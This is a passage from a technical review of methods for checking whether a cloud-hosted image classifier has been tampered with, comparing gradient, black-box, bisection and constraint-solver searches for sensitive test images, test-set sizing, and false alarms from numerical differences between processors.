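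S(x) = ‖h‖² × Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ²(δᵢⱼ − pⱼ)²,

where h is the feature vector, p₀ to p₉ are the output probabilities, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Computing this requires only one ordinary run of the network. Its gradient requires one ordinary backward pass, so the owner never has to differentiate a derivative.

This weakens the case for maximising S by black-box search, as Phan-Trong and colleagues do. Even the shortcut above requires h, which is inside the network, so anyone who can compute S can normally also get its gradient with little extra computation.

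#### Timings for a derivative-free method

Wang and colleagues report that their derivative-free method, PublicCheck, is hundreds of times faster than gradient ascent. On face images, gradient ascent took 2,965 seconds to generate 100 sensitive samples, and selecting the best ten took another 725 seconds. That is 369 seconds for each sample kept, compared with about one second for a PublicCheck image.

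However, the one-second figure applies when PublicCheck adds random variations with a standard deviation of 0.5, and it then needs nine images to reach 100% detection. At the default of 0.05, five images are enough, but each face image takes 9.1 seconds. Without the selection step, a sensitive sample takes about 30 seconds. The fairer comparison is therefore 30 seconds against 9, which still excludes the time to train PublicCheck's autoencoder. For an owner who needs ten test images, the difference is a few minutes.

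### Whether black-box search finds better inputs

Kuttichira and colleagues make the most direct comparison. Their published code trains a local network and a VAE, then compares the detection rates of a random training image, a VerIDeep sample and a sample from BCD, their Bayesian search. They call VerIDeep a "local optimization method" and argue for BCD on the grounds that a global search can escape minor peaks. Neither the code's documentation nor the paper's abstract gives detection rates, so they don't show how large any advantage was. Neither mentions how many starting images VerIDeep could use, which matters because restarting from another image is the obvious way to escape a minor peak.

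Phan-Trong and colleagues compare NeuralBO only with other black-box searches. Their results can show which of these searches works best, but not whether an owner with access to the network's gradients should use any of them.

Wang and colleagues compare PublicCheck, which uses a derivative-free search, with sensitive samples, which are found by gradient ascent. With two inputs, PublicCheck detected 98% of compressed CIFAR-10 models, against about 84.4% for sensitive samples and less than 10% for random training images. PublicCheck and sensitive samples detected backdoors about equally well. Wang and colleagues suggest that sensitive samples do worse on compression because pruning removes weights with little activity, and a gradient-based score tends to neglect the same weights.

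The 84.4% should be read with some caution because it matches the detection rate that He and colleagues had published for two samples on CIFAR-10, where the miss rate was 15.56%. They tested a different network, compressed by storing its weights in 8 bits, whereas Wang and colleagues pruned theirs. The match may be a coincidence, but if the figure comes from the earlier paper, the two methods were not tested on the same altered models.

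In contrast, Hoque and colleagues found that IBSF and SDBF, which follow gradients, changed labels more often than PublicCheck. However, these methods differ in both what they maximise and how they search, as do PublicCheck and sensitive samples, so none of these results shows that black-box search finds better inputs than gradient ascent does on the same score.

### When gradients are unavailable or unhelpful

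#### Many local peaks

Gradient ascent can end on a minor peak, but the owner can restart it from another image, and MNIST has 60,000 training images to choose from. If only one climb in 20 reaches an excellent peak, climbing from 59 different images gives a 95% chance of reaching at least one. At 3.2 seconds per climb, this takes about three minutes.

The other climbs may still be useful, because the owner needs several test inputs and those from different peaks may activate different neurons. Docena and colleagues point out that a test input doesn't have to be optimal, as long as tampering changes its output clearly more than harmless differences between computers do.

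#### Steps without a useful derivative

Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient that passes through the rounding step becomes zero. The simplest solution is to search with continuous values, round the finished image and score it again. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, rounding all 784 pixels of an MNIST image typically moves it by a distance of about 0.03, while a typical digit is about 9 away from a blank image. Rounding rarely matters unless the image is so close to a decision boundary that rounding pushes it across.

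Other processing steps, such as file compression, can change an image more. The owner can often ignore the step when computing the gradient and apply it only when scoring. If that gradient guides the search poorly, black-box search is a reasonable alternative because it needs only the final score.

#### Sealed models

The case for derivative-free search is strongest for the broker, who has a sealed executable file and can't compute S. An owner who deploys a compiled copy needs such a search less, because they can generate the samples on the uncompiled version and then check that the compiled one gives the same labels.

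PublicCheck suits the broker, but its loss uses the logarithms of the output probabilities. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) also needs the model's probabilities. It repeatedly alters ordinary training images to reduce the variance of the predicted probabilities, which is smallest when all classes (ten, for digits) are equally likely. The paper reports detecting changes to a model as small as 0.0001.

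If the sealed file returns only labels, a broker can find a boundary by bisection. They take an image that the model labels 4 and one that it labels 9, and query the image halfway between them. If the model labels the new image 4, it replaces the original 4. Otherwise, it replaces the 9. Each query halves the distance between two images with different labels. With 8-bit images, eight queries bring the two within one brightness level at every pixel. The resulting images are close to a boundary but, as with PublicCheck, the outputs there are not necessarily especially sensitive to the weights.

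Wang and colleagues also describe a broker who can train a substitute model on similar data. The broker then makes an attacked copy of the substitute and looks for images that the two models label differently. On CIFAR-10, this raised the backdoor detection rate by about 11 percentage points when testing with a single input, but with five inputs both versions of PublicCheck detected every attack. The broker has the weights of the substitute and its copy, so gradients are available again.

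### Searching with a constraint solver

Docena and colleagues replace the step-by-step search with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. The network's owner writes the network as equations and adds conditions that describe a good test image.

Docena and colleagues write the conditions for one typical trojan attack, because requiring the image to expose every possible altered network would make the problem far too hard. They assume the attacker changes only the last layer, raising the largest 30% of its weights by 0.05 to 0.25 and lowering the rest or leaving them unchanged. The solver then looks for small changes to a real image that would make this attack raise the score of the attacker's chosen class by at least 1 (before conversion to a probability).

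The difficulty comes from the nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero. Each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 60 such neurons has 2⁶⁰ possible combinations, about 10¹⁸. To avoid trying them blindly, the method first runs the training images through the network and records which state is more common for each neuron. It then proceeds as follows:

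1. Fix every neuron in its more common state and run the solver.
2. If the solver finds no image within the time limit, release the neuron whose record was closest to even.
3. Run the solver again, and keep releasing neurons until it finds an image.

Docena and colleagues tested this on small networks that tell stop signs from speed-limit signs in 14 by 14 pixel greyscale images. The solver succeeded on two of six networks without the method for fixing neurons and on five with it, taking 36 to 264 seconds with a 20-second limit on each attempt. It ran out of resources on the largest network, with about 25,000 weights. The digit network has 669,706 weights, 27 times as many.

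Actual trojan attacks changed the output probability for the samples by between 2.5 and 98.6 percentage points, while storing the same networks' weights with 16 bits instead of 32 changed it by at most 0.004 points. Docena and colleagues therefore count only changes of at least one point as evidence of an attack, which avoids false alarms from rounding differences.

A one-point threshold is of little use to an owner who sees only labels, since a shift of 2.5 points usually leaves the label unchanged. The owner could instead require the assumed attack to change the label, because a solver accepts any condition that the owner can write down. If it finishes in time, a solver can also prove that no image within the permitted range meets the conditions, which neither gradient ascent nor black-box search can do.

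### Which method to use

The choice depends mainly on what the tester can access and what the host returns:

- Cheap queries: start by sending a few hundred ordinary images, beginning with those that the original finds hardest to decide. If no label changes, a small alteration is still possible.
- Weights available, host returns only labels: follow gradients towards multi-way ties from many starting images. This is the best default for the digit classifier.
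- Weights available, host returns probabilities: use gradient ascent on the sensitivity score, again with many starting images.
- Weights available, but the score has no useful gradient: use black-box search, starting from the best images that gradient ascent has found for a similar, smoother score. This applies when the score counts changed labels among modified copies.
- Sealed model that returns probabilities: search the latent space of an autoencoder, as PublicCheck does, or train a substitute and follow its gradients.
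- Sealed model that returns only labels: use bisection between images with different labels.
- Very small network, and the tester needs proof that no suitable image exists: use a constraint solver.

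## Building the test set and reading the answers

Any of the searches gives the owner of the digit classifier a pool of candidate images. The owner then has to decide how many and which ones to send, and what to conclude if the host's labels differ from the original model's.

### How many inputs to send

As noted earlier, s independent inputs with flip rate p will all miss the tampering with probability (1 − p)ˢ. The detection rate is therefore

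1 − (1 − p)ˢ.

For a detection rate of c, the owner needs log(1 − c) / log(1 − p) inputs, rounded up.

| Flip rate p | Inputs for 95% detection | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 21 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 688 |

Le Merrer and Trédan use this formula and report that 99% detection takes 6 inputs for p = 0.5 and 458 for p = 0.01. They seem to have rounded down, since 6 inputs at p = 0.5 detect only 98.4% of tampered models.

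The owner usually knows p only as an average over many possible changes, and relying on that average can make the test set too small. Suppose half of the likely tampered models flip each input with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5, for which the table gives seven inputs. But seven inputs miss 48% of the harder-to-detect models, so the overall detection rate is only 76%. Reaching 99% takes 38 inputs. It is safer to plan for the lowest flip rate that the owner cares about.

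### Near-copies and how to avoid them

The test images are not independent if the search keeps returning to the same peak. Seven near-copies of one image with a flip rate of 0.5 will nearly always change label together or not at all, so they detect about 50% of tampered models, compared with 99% for seven independent images.

In the two-class network from earlier, a second test image adds less the more similar its features are to the first image's. Consider two images that the network labels 4, both very close to the boundary with 9. When independent, normally distributed noise is added to the last layer's weights, the correlation ρ between the changes in the two images' margins equals the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. The probability that at least one image changes label is 3/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

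| Cosine between feature vectors | Detection rate with two images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 52% |
| 1 | 50% |

In a network that replaces negative values with zero, features are never negative, so the cosine can't fall below zero. Two images on the same side of this boundary are therefore independent at best.

Near-copies on opposite sides of the boundary are much more useful. If tampering lowers the margin, the label 4 changes to 9, and if it raises the margin, the label 9 changes to 4. In this simple model, the pair detects any shift larger than the images' distance from the boundary, which is almost every shift. The bisection method described earlier ends with such a pair. However, the pair tests only one place on one boundary, and some changes to the weights won't move the boundary there.

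To get more variety, the owner can start searches from different digits and look for pairs on different boundaries. Ten digits give 45 possible boundaries, though some may be hard to reach. The owner can also reject a new image if its feature vector has a cosine similarity above, say, 0.9 with that of an accepted image on the same side of the same boundary.

Le Merrer and Trédan's random black-and-white images are varied without any search, since two of them differ in about 392 of the 784 pixels. Their features may still be alike, because a network can respond similarly to many unfamiliar images. The check on feature vectors is therefore worthwhile here too.

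Another of their methods adds a small random amount to every weight of a copy and keeps the test images whose labels change. These images come from different parts of the dataset, but the same random change altered all their labels. If that change moved a boundary in one direction, the method collects images on the side the boundary moved into and may miss those on the other side. An owner could avoid this by drawing a new random change for each image, or by using each change together with its opposite.

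### Choosing inputs that activate different neurons

Even a varied set can leave some weights untested. When a neuron is inactive for an image, that image can't reveal changes to the last-layer weights attached to the neuron, or small changes to the weights leading into it that leave it inactive.

He and colleagues therefore choose a set of images that together activate as many neurons as possible. Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means no known method solves large cases efficiently, so their algorithm, Maximum Active-Neuron Cover, is greedy. It records which neurons each candidate activates, then repeatedly adds the candidate that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

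Suppose there are eight neurons and four candidates, and the owner wants three images. The table shows how many uncovered neurons each candidate would add in each round.

| Candidate | Active neurons | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | **5** | – | – |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4, 6, 7 | 3 | **2** | – |
| D | 5, 8 | 2 | 1 | **1** |

The procedure chooses A, C and D, which together activate all eight neurons. Ranking the candidates by how many neurons each activates on its own would give A, B and C, even though B activates only neurons that A also activates, and would leave neuron 8 untested.

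Greedy selection doesn't always find the best set of images. Suppose there are six neurons and we can choose two images. One image activates neurons 1 to 4, a second activates 1, 2 and 5, and a third activates 3, 4 and 6. Greedy selection takes the first image and then either of the others, which covers five neurons, although the second and third together would cover all six. Greedy selection always covers at least 63% as many neurons as the best set of the same size.

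In an example from He and colleagues, ten selected images activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons in a face-recognition network. An attacker who changed only the outgoing weights of the other 800 would leave all ten answers unchanged. Still, the selection seems to help in practice. On their compressed CIFAR-10 network, one input detected the change 50.29% of the time. If inputs detected the change independently, two would catch it 75.3% of the time and three 87.7%, but the measured rates were 84.68% and 95.23%.

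An image that activates a neuron doesn't necessarily test all of the neuron's outgoing weights. On the boundary between 4 and 9, the score for 2 may be so low that changing the weights leading to it can't affect the label. An owner could therefore count neuron–digit pairs instead of neurons alone. An image on the 4–9 boundary would cover an active neuron's connections to 4 and 9 but not its connection to 2. Counting pairs would also favour images from many different boundaries.

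### What more detailed answers add

The owner needs fewer inputs if the host returns more than one label. The table gives the detection rates that He and colleagues measured on the same compressed CIFAR-10 network, in percent and averaged over repeated draws of the test inputs.

| Inputs | Top-1 label | Top three labels | Top class's probability, two decimals | All probabilities, one decimal | All probabilities, two decimals |
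|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.29 | 100 | 49.79 | 54.07 | 71.21 |
| 2 | 84.68 | 100 | 69.92 | 89.13 | 94.45 |
| 3 | 95.23 | 100 | 87.94 | 97.71 | 99.25 |
| 5 | 99.14 | 100 | 98.92 | 99.78 | 99.99 |

The top three labels reveal more than all ten probabilities, probably because the probabilities are rounded. If the second and third classes have probabilities of 0.0012 and 0.0011, both appear as 0.00 at two decimals. A small change to the weights can reverse their order, which changes the list of labels but not the rounded probabilities.

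Rounding also explains the weak results for the top class's probability. According to He and colleagues, most of these probabilities round to 100% in the compressed model. Detection rates are lower than for the label alone, so this test probably compared only the probabilities. An owner who compares both the label and the probability will detect at least as much as with the label alone.

The 100% rate comes from one compressed network, so it doesn't show that one input with three labels will expose every kind of tampering. Harmless differences in how computers calculate may also change the order of two tiny probabilities.

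### Why an unchanged model can give a different answer

The earlier claim that false alarms can't occur assumes that identical weights always give identical answers. Le Merrer and Trédan state this assumption explicitly. It holds for the mathematical function the network represents, but computers only approximate that function.

The same neural network can give different outputs on different processors because of rounding. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives the example of a computer that keeps only one significant digit. It calculates (7 + 4) − 5 as 10 − 5 = 5, because it rounds 11 to 10, but it calculates 7 + (4 − 5) as 7 − 1 = 6. Real computers keep many more digits, but a neural network adds up thousands of products, and different processors add them in different orders.

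Schlögl and colleagues ran image classifiers on 75 combinations of processor, core count and memory, using the same software version. The same model and image produced up to 26 different lists of probabilities across these combinations. Each ordinary processor gave the same results every time. On graphics processors (GPUs), 39 of 99 outputs were not repeatable even on the same machine, because the software timed several algorithms at the start of each session and picked the fastest. In 33 runs on one GPU, the software used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs.

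That problem arose with convolutions, operations that slide a small filter across an image. The plain digit network has none, but the results of its matrix multiplications can still vary between machines. NVIDIA's *Odds and Ends*, a documentation page for its library of neural-network routines, says that most routines give identical results on GPUs of the same architecture with the same library version. It doesn't guarantee identical results across different architectures for any routine.

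Software updates and traffic can also affect the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that different versions of a maths library may give different results for a fraction of inputs. *DiFR* (2025), a study of language models, explains that the order of additions often depends on how many requests a server processes together, and therefore on how busy it is. The same could happen with a digit classifier if the host groups images into batches.

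On ordinary images, these differences rarely change the label. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small CIFAR-10 classifier on a Raspberry Pi and changed only the software component that carries out the calculations. The raw outputs differed on all 1,000 images, but no label changed. An owner checking for exact matches in the raw outputs would have had 1,000 false alarms. With 8-bit weights and activations, the outputs were identical across both components and all four devices, because integer sums don't depend on the order of addition. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra warn that some Intel-type processors can break this rule by capping intermediate results.

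#### Inputs near a decision boundary

Test inputs have small margins by design, so small numerical differences are more likely to change their labels than those of images with large margins. In *iNNformant*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) searched for images whose label depends on the processor. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and ran the same network in the same software container on several processors. The network labelled one image "Shirt" with 50.00011% confidence on an AMD processor and "Coat" with 49.99996% confidence on an older Intel one. Starting from 400 test images, the search found an image that singled out one of four processor families in 70.5% of cases.

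The risk extends beyond ordinary processors. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a medical image classifier, ResNet-18, with one software setup on a single device and with others on several GPUs. By changing each pixel by at most 0.03, they made the single-device and multi-GPU setups disagree on 21 to 27% of images, although the weights were the same. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) likewise show that an attacker can amplify tiny differences between maths libraries.

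All of these searches used the differences between machines as a guide, so their success rates overstate the risk for an owner who searches only on the original model. But they do show that false alarms can happen. If a sensitive sample lies almost exactly on a decision boundary, the model's answer may change because the host bought new processors, even if nobody tampered with the model.

### How much margin to leave

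The owner can avoid most false alarms by keeping test inputs from getting too close to the boundary. In the *iNNformant* example, the processors' probabilities differed by about a millionth, which near a tie changes the margin by several millionths. A required margin of 0.001 would be more than 100 times larger than that change. With two classes, this margin means probabilities of about 50.025% and 49.975%.

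A margin of this size costs little unless the tampering is tiny. Suppose tampering shifts the margin by a normally distributed amount with mean zero. The flip rate at the boundary is always 50%. At a margin of 0.001, it depends on the standard deviation of the shift:

| Standard deviation of the shift | Flip rate at a margin of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.6% |
| 0.01 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 16% |
| 0.0001 | practically 0% |

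The right margin depends on the host's setup. Earlier experiments with Apple's CoreML format showed that converting a model can change labels near a decision boundary, even without quantisation. The owner should therefore run the original model on several processors and software versions, record the largest change in margin, and require test inputs to have a margin perhaps ten times that large. If the contract allows the host to use lower precision, the owner should include it in these runs.

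It also helps to include inputs with several margins, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. If only the closest inputs change label, a numerical difference is a plausible explanation. If inputs with a margin of 0.1 change as well, altered weights are much more likely.

The owner can also require two changed labels before raising an alarm. Suppose harmless differences flip the label of each of seven inputs with probability 1%. If the flips are independent, at least one label flips in 6.8% of checks, but two or more flip in only 0.2%. However, this rule misses more tampered models. With a flip rate of 0.5, seven inputs produce two or more changes in 93.75% of tampered models, and the owner needs 11 inputs to get back to 99%. Harmless flips may also cluster, since a new processor affects all inputs at once, so this rule can't replace a sufficient margin.

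### A testing procedure

An owner who sees only labels could proceed as follows:

1. Generate a large pool of candidates from different starting digits, including pairs on opposite sides of each boundary.
2. Round the pixels to the values that the host will receive, then discard candidates whose margin is too small.
3. Use the neuron-cover procedure to choose a set, and measure its detection rate as a whole on tampered copies that played no part in the search. This avoids assuming that the inputs are independent.
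4. Store the images, labels and margins, along with a record of the computing environment. Riach (2019), in *Determinism in Deep Learning*, lists what has to stay the same for exact repeatability on GPUs: their number and architecture, the versions of the driver, libraries and framework, and how the work is distributed across machines.
5. Send each image several times, on different days if possible, because repeats within one session may all use the same algorithm and machine.
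6. If labels differ, ask the host whether its hardware or software has changed, and try to reproduce the difference by running the original in the new environment.

If the same image gets different labels on different days, the cause may be numerical variation, but the host may also be sending some requests to another model. If it always gets the same wrong label, random variation is unlikely, but the cause could still be a consistent difference between the owner's processor and the host's. If the original weights produce the same label in the host's reported environment, tampering isn't needed to explain it.

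If the host returns probabilities, the owner should compare them within a tolerance based on the same trials. When the host rounds to two decimals, a difference of 0.01 may come from a tiny change in a value near a rounding threshold, such as 0.505.

Hoque and colleagues showed that unusual sensitivity can itself make test queries recognisable, which weakens the check.

The owner has to generate a new test set after every legitimate update because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, the method can't distinguish an update from an attack. Recording new labels for the old images isn't enough, since the update may have moved the decision boundaries away from them, leaving them no more sensitive than ordinary images. The old images can still serve as starting points for the new search, which will often be shorter if the update was small.

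## What the handwritten-digit experiments found

Two studies provide much of the evidence on how well specially chosen inputs expose a tampered digit classifier. Phan-Trong and colleagues searched for sensitive images with NeuralBO and tested them against random noise in the weights. Le Merrer and Trédan chose images in much simpler ways and tested them against five kinds of change.

### A thousand noisy copies of one classifier

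Phan-Trong and colleagues started with one digit classifier that was 93% accurate. They made 1,000 tampered copies by adding random noise to every weight, and the copies had an average accuracy of 87.73%. They then searched the 7 by 7 grids for images with a high sensitivity score, enlarged the best ones, and compared the top-1 labels that the copies and the original gave them.

Eight images found by NeuralBO detected nearly 90% of the copies. Eight images from any of the six competing searches detected fewer. Those searches, which use Gaussian processes, random forests or neural networks, were also the competitors on the synthetic functions. One of them, DNGO, trains a neural network to reduce each input to a few features and then fits a linear model to those features. Phan-Trong and colleagues plot the comparison as curves and give no numbers for the competitors.

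The digit experiments used the Frobenius norm as the score to maximise, whereas He and colleagues maximise its square. The same image maximises both, but the unsquared norm is easier for a surrogate to fit. In the two-class example, the squared score falls about 600-fold between the decision boundary and 99% confidence, while the unsquared score falls only about 25-fold.

Phan-Trong and colleagues leave out several details needed to repeat the experiment. They don't give the size or distribution of the noise, the classifier's architecture, or the number of images each search could score. On a 49-dimensional grid, the budgets for their other experiments would correspond to between 980 and 6,000 evaluations. They also don't say whether the eight images came from one search or eight.

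### What eight ordinary images would have detected

The two accuracy figures make it possible to estimate how ordinary test images would have done. Accuracy fell by 5.27 percentage points, so at least 5.27% of the test images changed label on an average copy. If eight randomly chosen images each have that flip rate, they detect

1 − (1 − 0.0527)⁸ = 35%

of the copies, and 43 images detect 90%.

The flip rate is higher than 5.27% if any images that the original network misread also changed label. Let b be the share of test images that went from wrong to right, and c the share that went from one wrong digit to another. Accuracy fell by 5.27 percentage points, so the share that went from right to wrong must be 5.27% + b, and the total flip rate is 5.27% + 2b + c. The original network misread 7% of the images, so b + c can't exceed 7%. The total is therefore at most 19.27%, which would require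 b = 7% and c = 0.

| Test images | Flip rate | Detection with eight | Images for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, lowest possible flip rate | 5.27% | 35% | 43 |
| Ordinary, highest possible flip rate | 19.27% | 82% | 11 |
| NeuralBO | 25% (implied) | nearly 90% | about 8 |
| Independent images exactly on a two-way boundary | 50% | 99.6% | 4 |

The highest rate is unrealistic because the noise would have to correct all the original's mistakes. The lowest is probably too low, because on Le Merrer and Trédan's backdoored networks, about ten or more times as many labels changed as the fall in accuracy alone would imply. The search therefore cut the number of queries by a factor of about five at most.

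These figures assume that all copies are equally hard to detect. Phan-Trong and colleagues report the average accuracy as 87.73% ± 0.08% without saying what the ± means. If it were the standard deviation across copies, a typical copy would differ from the average by only eight images in 10,000. Noise that makes more than 500 correct answers wrong should produce about twice that spread, even if it affected each image independently. The 0.08% is more likely the standard error of the average, which for 1,000 copies implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Testing with eight ordinary images would then still detect at least 34% of the copies, but detecting 90% could take nearly 60 images instead of 43.

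As the last row of the table shows, the NeuralBO images also fell well short of what is possible. Eight of them detected only about as many tampered models as 3.3 independent images on a two-way boundary would. The search may have raised the score by lengthening the feature vector and stopped short of the boundary, or several of the eight images may have been near-copies of one another. An owner could tell which explanation is right by testing the images one at a time. Near-copies on a boundary would each detect about half of the tampered models but add little to one another, while varied images away from the boundary would each detect about a quarter.

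### What the comparison leaves out

All six competing methods use a surrogate to choose images. The experiment includes neither ordinary test images nor gradient ascent, although Kuttichira and colleagues had compared their Bayesian search with both in 2019, and Gupta is an author of both papers. It also leaves out random 7 by 7 grids, which would most directly test whether the search contributed anything. A random grid looks nothing like a digit, so the classifier's prediction for it may well be uncertain without any search.

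The tampering was independent noise on every weight, which, as explained earlier, is the case that best justifies the score. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the score works for pruning or retraining.

The experiment also does not test backdoors, because Phan-Trong and colleagues planted no trigger in any of the networks. They describe an adversary with "backdoor access" to the cloud, but this means a hidden way into the host's system.

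With the 1,000 copies, the detection rate of a given set of images has a standard error of only about one percentage point. But every copy comes from the same original, so the experiment covers only one classifier. Phan-Trong and colleagues report repeated searches and significance tests for the synthetic functions but not for the digit images, so the experiment doesn't show how much the detection rate varies from one search to the next.

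### Choosing test images without a long search

Le Merrer and Trédan compare four ways of choosing test images, each requiring different knowledge of the original model. They include ordinary images, which the NeuralBO comparison lacks.

**Ordinary images** (SM, for "strawman") are a random selection from the MNIST test set. The owner needs only some images and the original network's labels for them.

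**Random black-and-white images** (GRID) have each of their 784 pixels set to black or white at random, so the owner needs to know only the input format to generate them. A network is trained to label realistic digits correctly, and someone who tampers with it tries to preserve those labels. Neither the training nor the tampering constrains how the network labels images far from any digit, so Le Merrer and Trédan expected the decision boundaries there to move more freely.

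**Weight-perturbation images** (WGHT) are ordinary images that change label when the owner adds a small random amount to every weight in a copy of the network. For the plain digit network, each amount lay between −0.07 and 0.07. Just over 100 of the 10,000 test images changed label, and these became the test set. The noise in Phan-Trong and colleagues' experiment changed far more of the labels, at least 5.27%.

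**Boundary adversarial images** (BADV) require the original's gradients. The method takes an ordinary image x with label y and computes

x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the training loss for x and y, ∇ₓJ is the list of its derivatives with respect to the pixels, and the sign function replaces each derivative with +1, 0 or −1. Every pixel with a nonzero derivative therefore gets brighter or darker by the same amount ε, in whichever direction makes the correct label less likely. This is a standard attack, the fast gradient sign method. Attackers choose ε large enough to fool the network on most images. At ε = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it succeeds on 97.5% of MNIST test images.

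Le Merrer and Trédan instead start with a low ε and raise it until at least 200 of the 10,000 images change label. Images that change label at such a small ε can't be far past the boundary. The final ε was 0.04 for the plain network, 0.08 for a convolutional one and 0.14 for a recurrent one, which processes the image as a sequence. In the plain network's case, an image that needed only 0.01 to cross the boundary still moves the full 0.04, so an owner could get closer to the boundary by choosing a separate ε for each image.

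#### Perturbation images against random noise

The weight-perturbation method would have been a natural competitor for NeuralBO because it selects images with the same kind of noise that Phan-Trong and colleagues used for tampering. Its flip rate depends on how the changes are spread over the test images. If q is the probability that an image changes label under a random draw of noise, an image selected with one draw changes label under another with probability

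average of q² / average of q,

where both averages are over all test images.

Suppose 4% of the test images change label in half of draws, 10% in a fifth, 25% in a twentieth, and the rest in none. The average flip rate is then 5.25%, close to the lower limit calculated above. Images selected because their label changed in a single draw would have an average flip rate of 28%, slightly above the 25% implied for NeuralBO. The distribution is invented, but it shows that labelling the test set twice could plausibly match the search. Keeping only images that change under several draws would raise the rate further.

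### Five kinds of change to three networks

Le Merrer and Trédan applied four changes to each of their three networks. The table gives the effect on accuracy in percentage points.

| Change | Plain network | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 bits | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Setting small weights to zero | −1.00 | −1.03 | −0.98 |
| Fine-tuning on 300 images | −0.95 | −1.33 | −0.02 |
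| Watermarking | −1.01 | −0.46 | −0.04 |

The fifth change was a backdoor, which they planted in a different convolutional network using publicly available code. It came in two variants, "L0" and "mask".

Le Merrer and Trédan used 100 test images at a time, and for the first four changes they ran each experiment ten times. All three alternatives did much better than ordinary images. Boundary adversarial images did best on average, followed by random black-and-white images and then weight-perturbation images. Most of the flip rates appear only in a chart, but the paper states the following ones as numbers. The last column gives the result of the sample-size formula for each chosen kind of image.

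| Change and network | Ordinary images | Chosen images | Chosen images for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, plain | 1% | about 50% (weight perturbation) | 7 |
| Small weights set to zero, plain | below 2% | 38.5% (weight perturbation) | 10 |
| Small weights set to zero, recurrent | below 2% | 79.1% (boundary adversarial) | 3 |
| Watermarking, recurrent | 0% | 86% (boundary adversarial) | 3 |
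| Backdoor "L0", convolutional | 5.24% | 45.6% (random black-and-white) | 8 |
| Backdoor "mask", convolutional | 5.29% | 45.0% (random black-and-white) | 8 |

A change that barely affects accuracy can still be easy to detect. Watermarking the recurrent network lowered its accuracy by 0.04 points but changed the labels it gave to 86% of the boundary adversarial images.

However, this combination favours the test. The watermarking method, which Le Merrer and Trédan had helped develop, retrains the network on adversarial examples until it gives them their original labels again. The boundary images are also adversarial examples, because a small step has just pushed them across the boundary to a wrong label. Watermarking therefore moves the boundary back across images of this kind. That would explain why the flip rate is well above 50%, the rate expected if the boundary were equally likely to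 move either way. Zeroing small weights gave a rate of 79.1%, so that change probably also moved the boundaries mostly in one direction.

Weight-perturbation images had a similar but smaller advantage. Le Merrer and Trédan tampered with the plain network by setting all weights below 0.0727 to zero, which changed those weights by amounts similar to the perturbations used to select the images.

These images did worst on the recurrent network. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that its architecture makes it more robust to direct changes in the weights. They note that it took about 900 passes through the training data to reach its best accuracy, whereas the other two networks took ten.

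#### How far to trust the random images

Random black-and-white images did strikingly well for a method that uses no information about the network. On the backdoored networks, eight such images would have a 99% chance of revealing the change if their labels changed independently. NeuralBO's eight images detected nearly 90% of the noisy copies. The two figures come from different networks and different kinds of tampering, so they don't show that random images are better. But the NeuralBO comparison left out random images, and these results make that a serious gap.

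There is also reason to be cautious about the 45%, the share of random images that changed label on each of two altered copies of one network. A network can respond similarly to many unfamiliar images, so it may give most random images the same one or two labels. Moving a single boundary could then change nearly half of the labels at once, but different tampering might leave that boundary alone and change none.

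### Very small changes

Le Merrer and Trédan also looked at how small a change the tests could detect. They set the plain network's weights to zero if they fell below a threshold, which they raised from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001. Accuracy fell noticeably from a threshold of about 0.05. At lower thresholds, the flip rate ranged from 0.01% to about 0.5% for ordinary images and from 1% to 10% for weight-perturbation images.

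The paper describes this as an advantage of nearly two orders of magnitude. At the low end, a flip rate of 0.01% corresponds to one image in a test set of 10,000, and a rate of 1% corresponds to one image in a selection of 100. The weight-perturbation method may therefore have selected the only test image that the tampering affected. This is still useful because the owner can find that image with 100 queries instead of up to 10,000, but the owner has to send all 100 because the other 99 images don't reveal the tampering.

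At the high end, 50 images in the test set (0.5%) could reveal the change, and ten of the selected images (10%) did. The selection therefore contained about a fifth of the revealing images, although it made up only 1% of the test set.

Both methods failed at a threshold of 0.004, as described earlier. Ordinary images can also fail to reveal larger changes. The 8-bit quantisation rounded values between −6 and 6 to 256 levels, 0.047 apart. If this rounding applied directly to the weights, it could move each weight by up to 0.024 and would set the smallest to zero. Yet none of the 100 ordinary images changed label on the plain or the recurrent network.

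### Tests on five large image classifiers

To test whether their results held beyond digits, Le Merrer and Trédan repeated part of the experiment on five image classifiers with between 4 million and 144 million weights: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121. They used 10,000 photographs from the VGGFace2 face dataset. They tampered with the classifiers only by setting small weights to zero, and averaged three runs for each combination of classifier and method.

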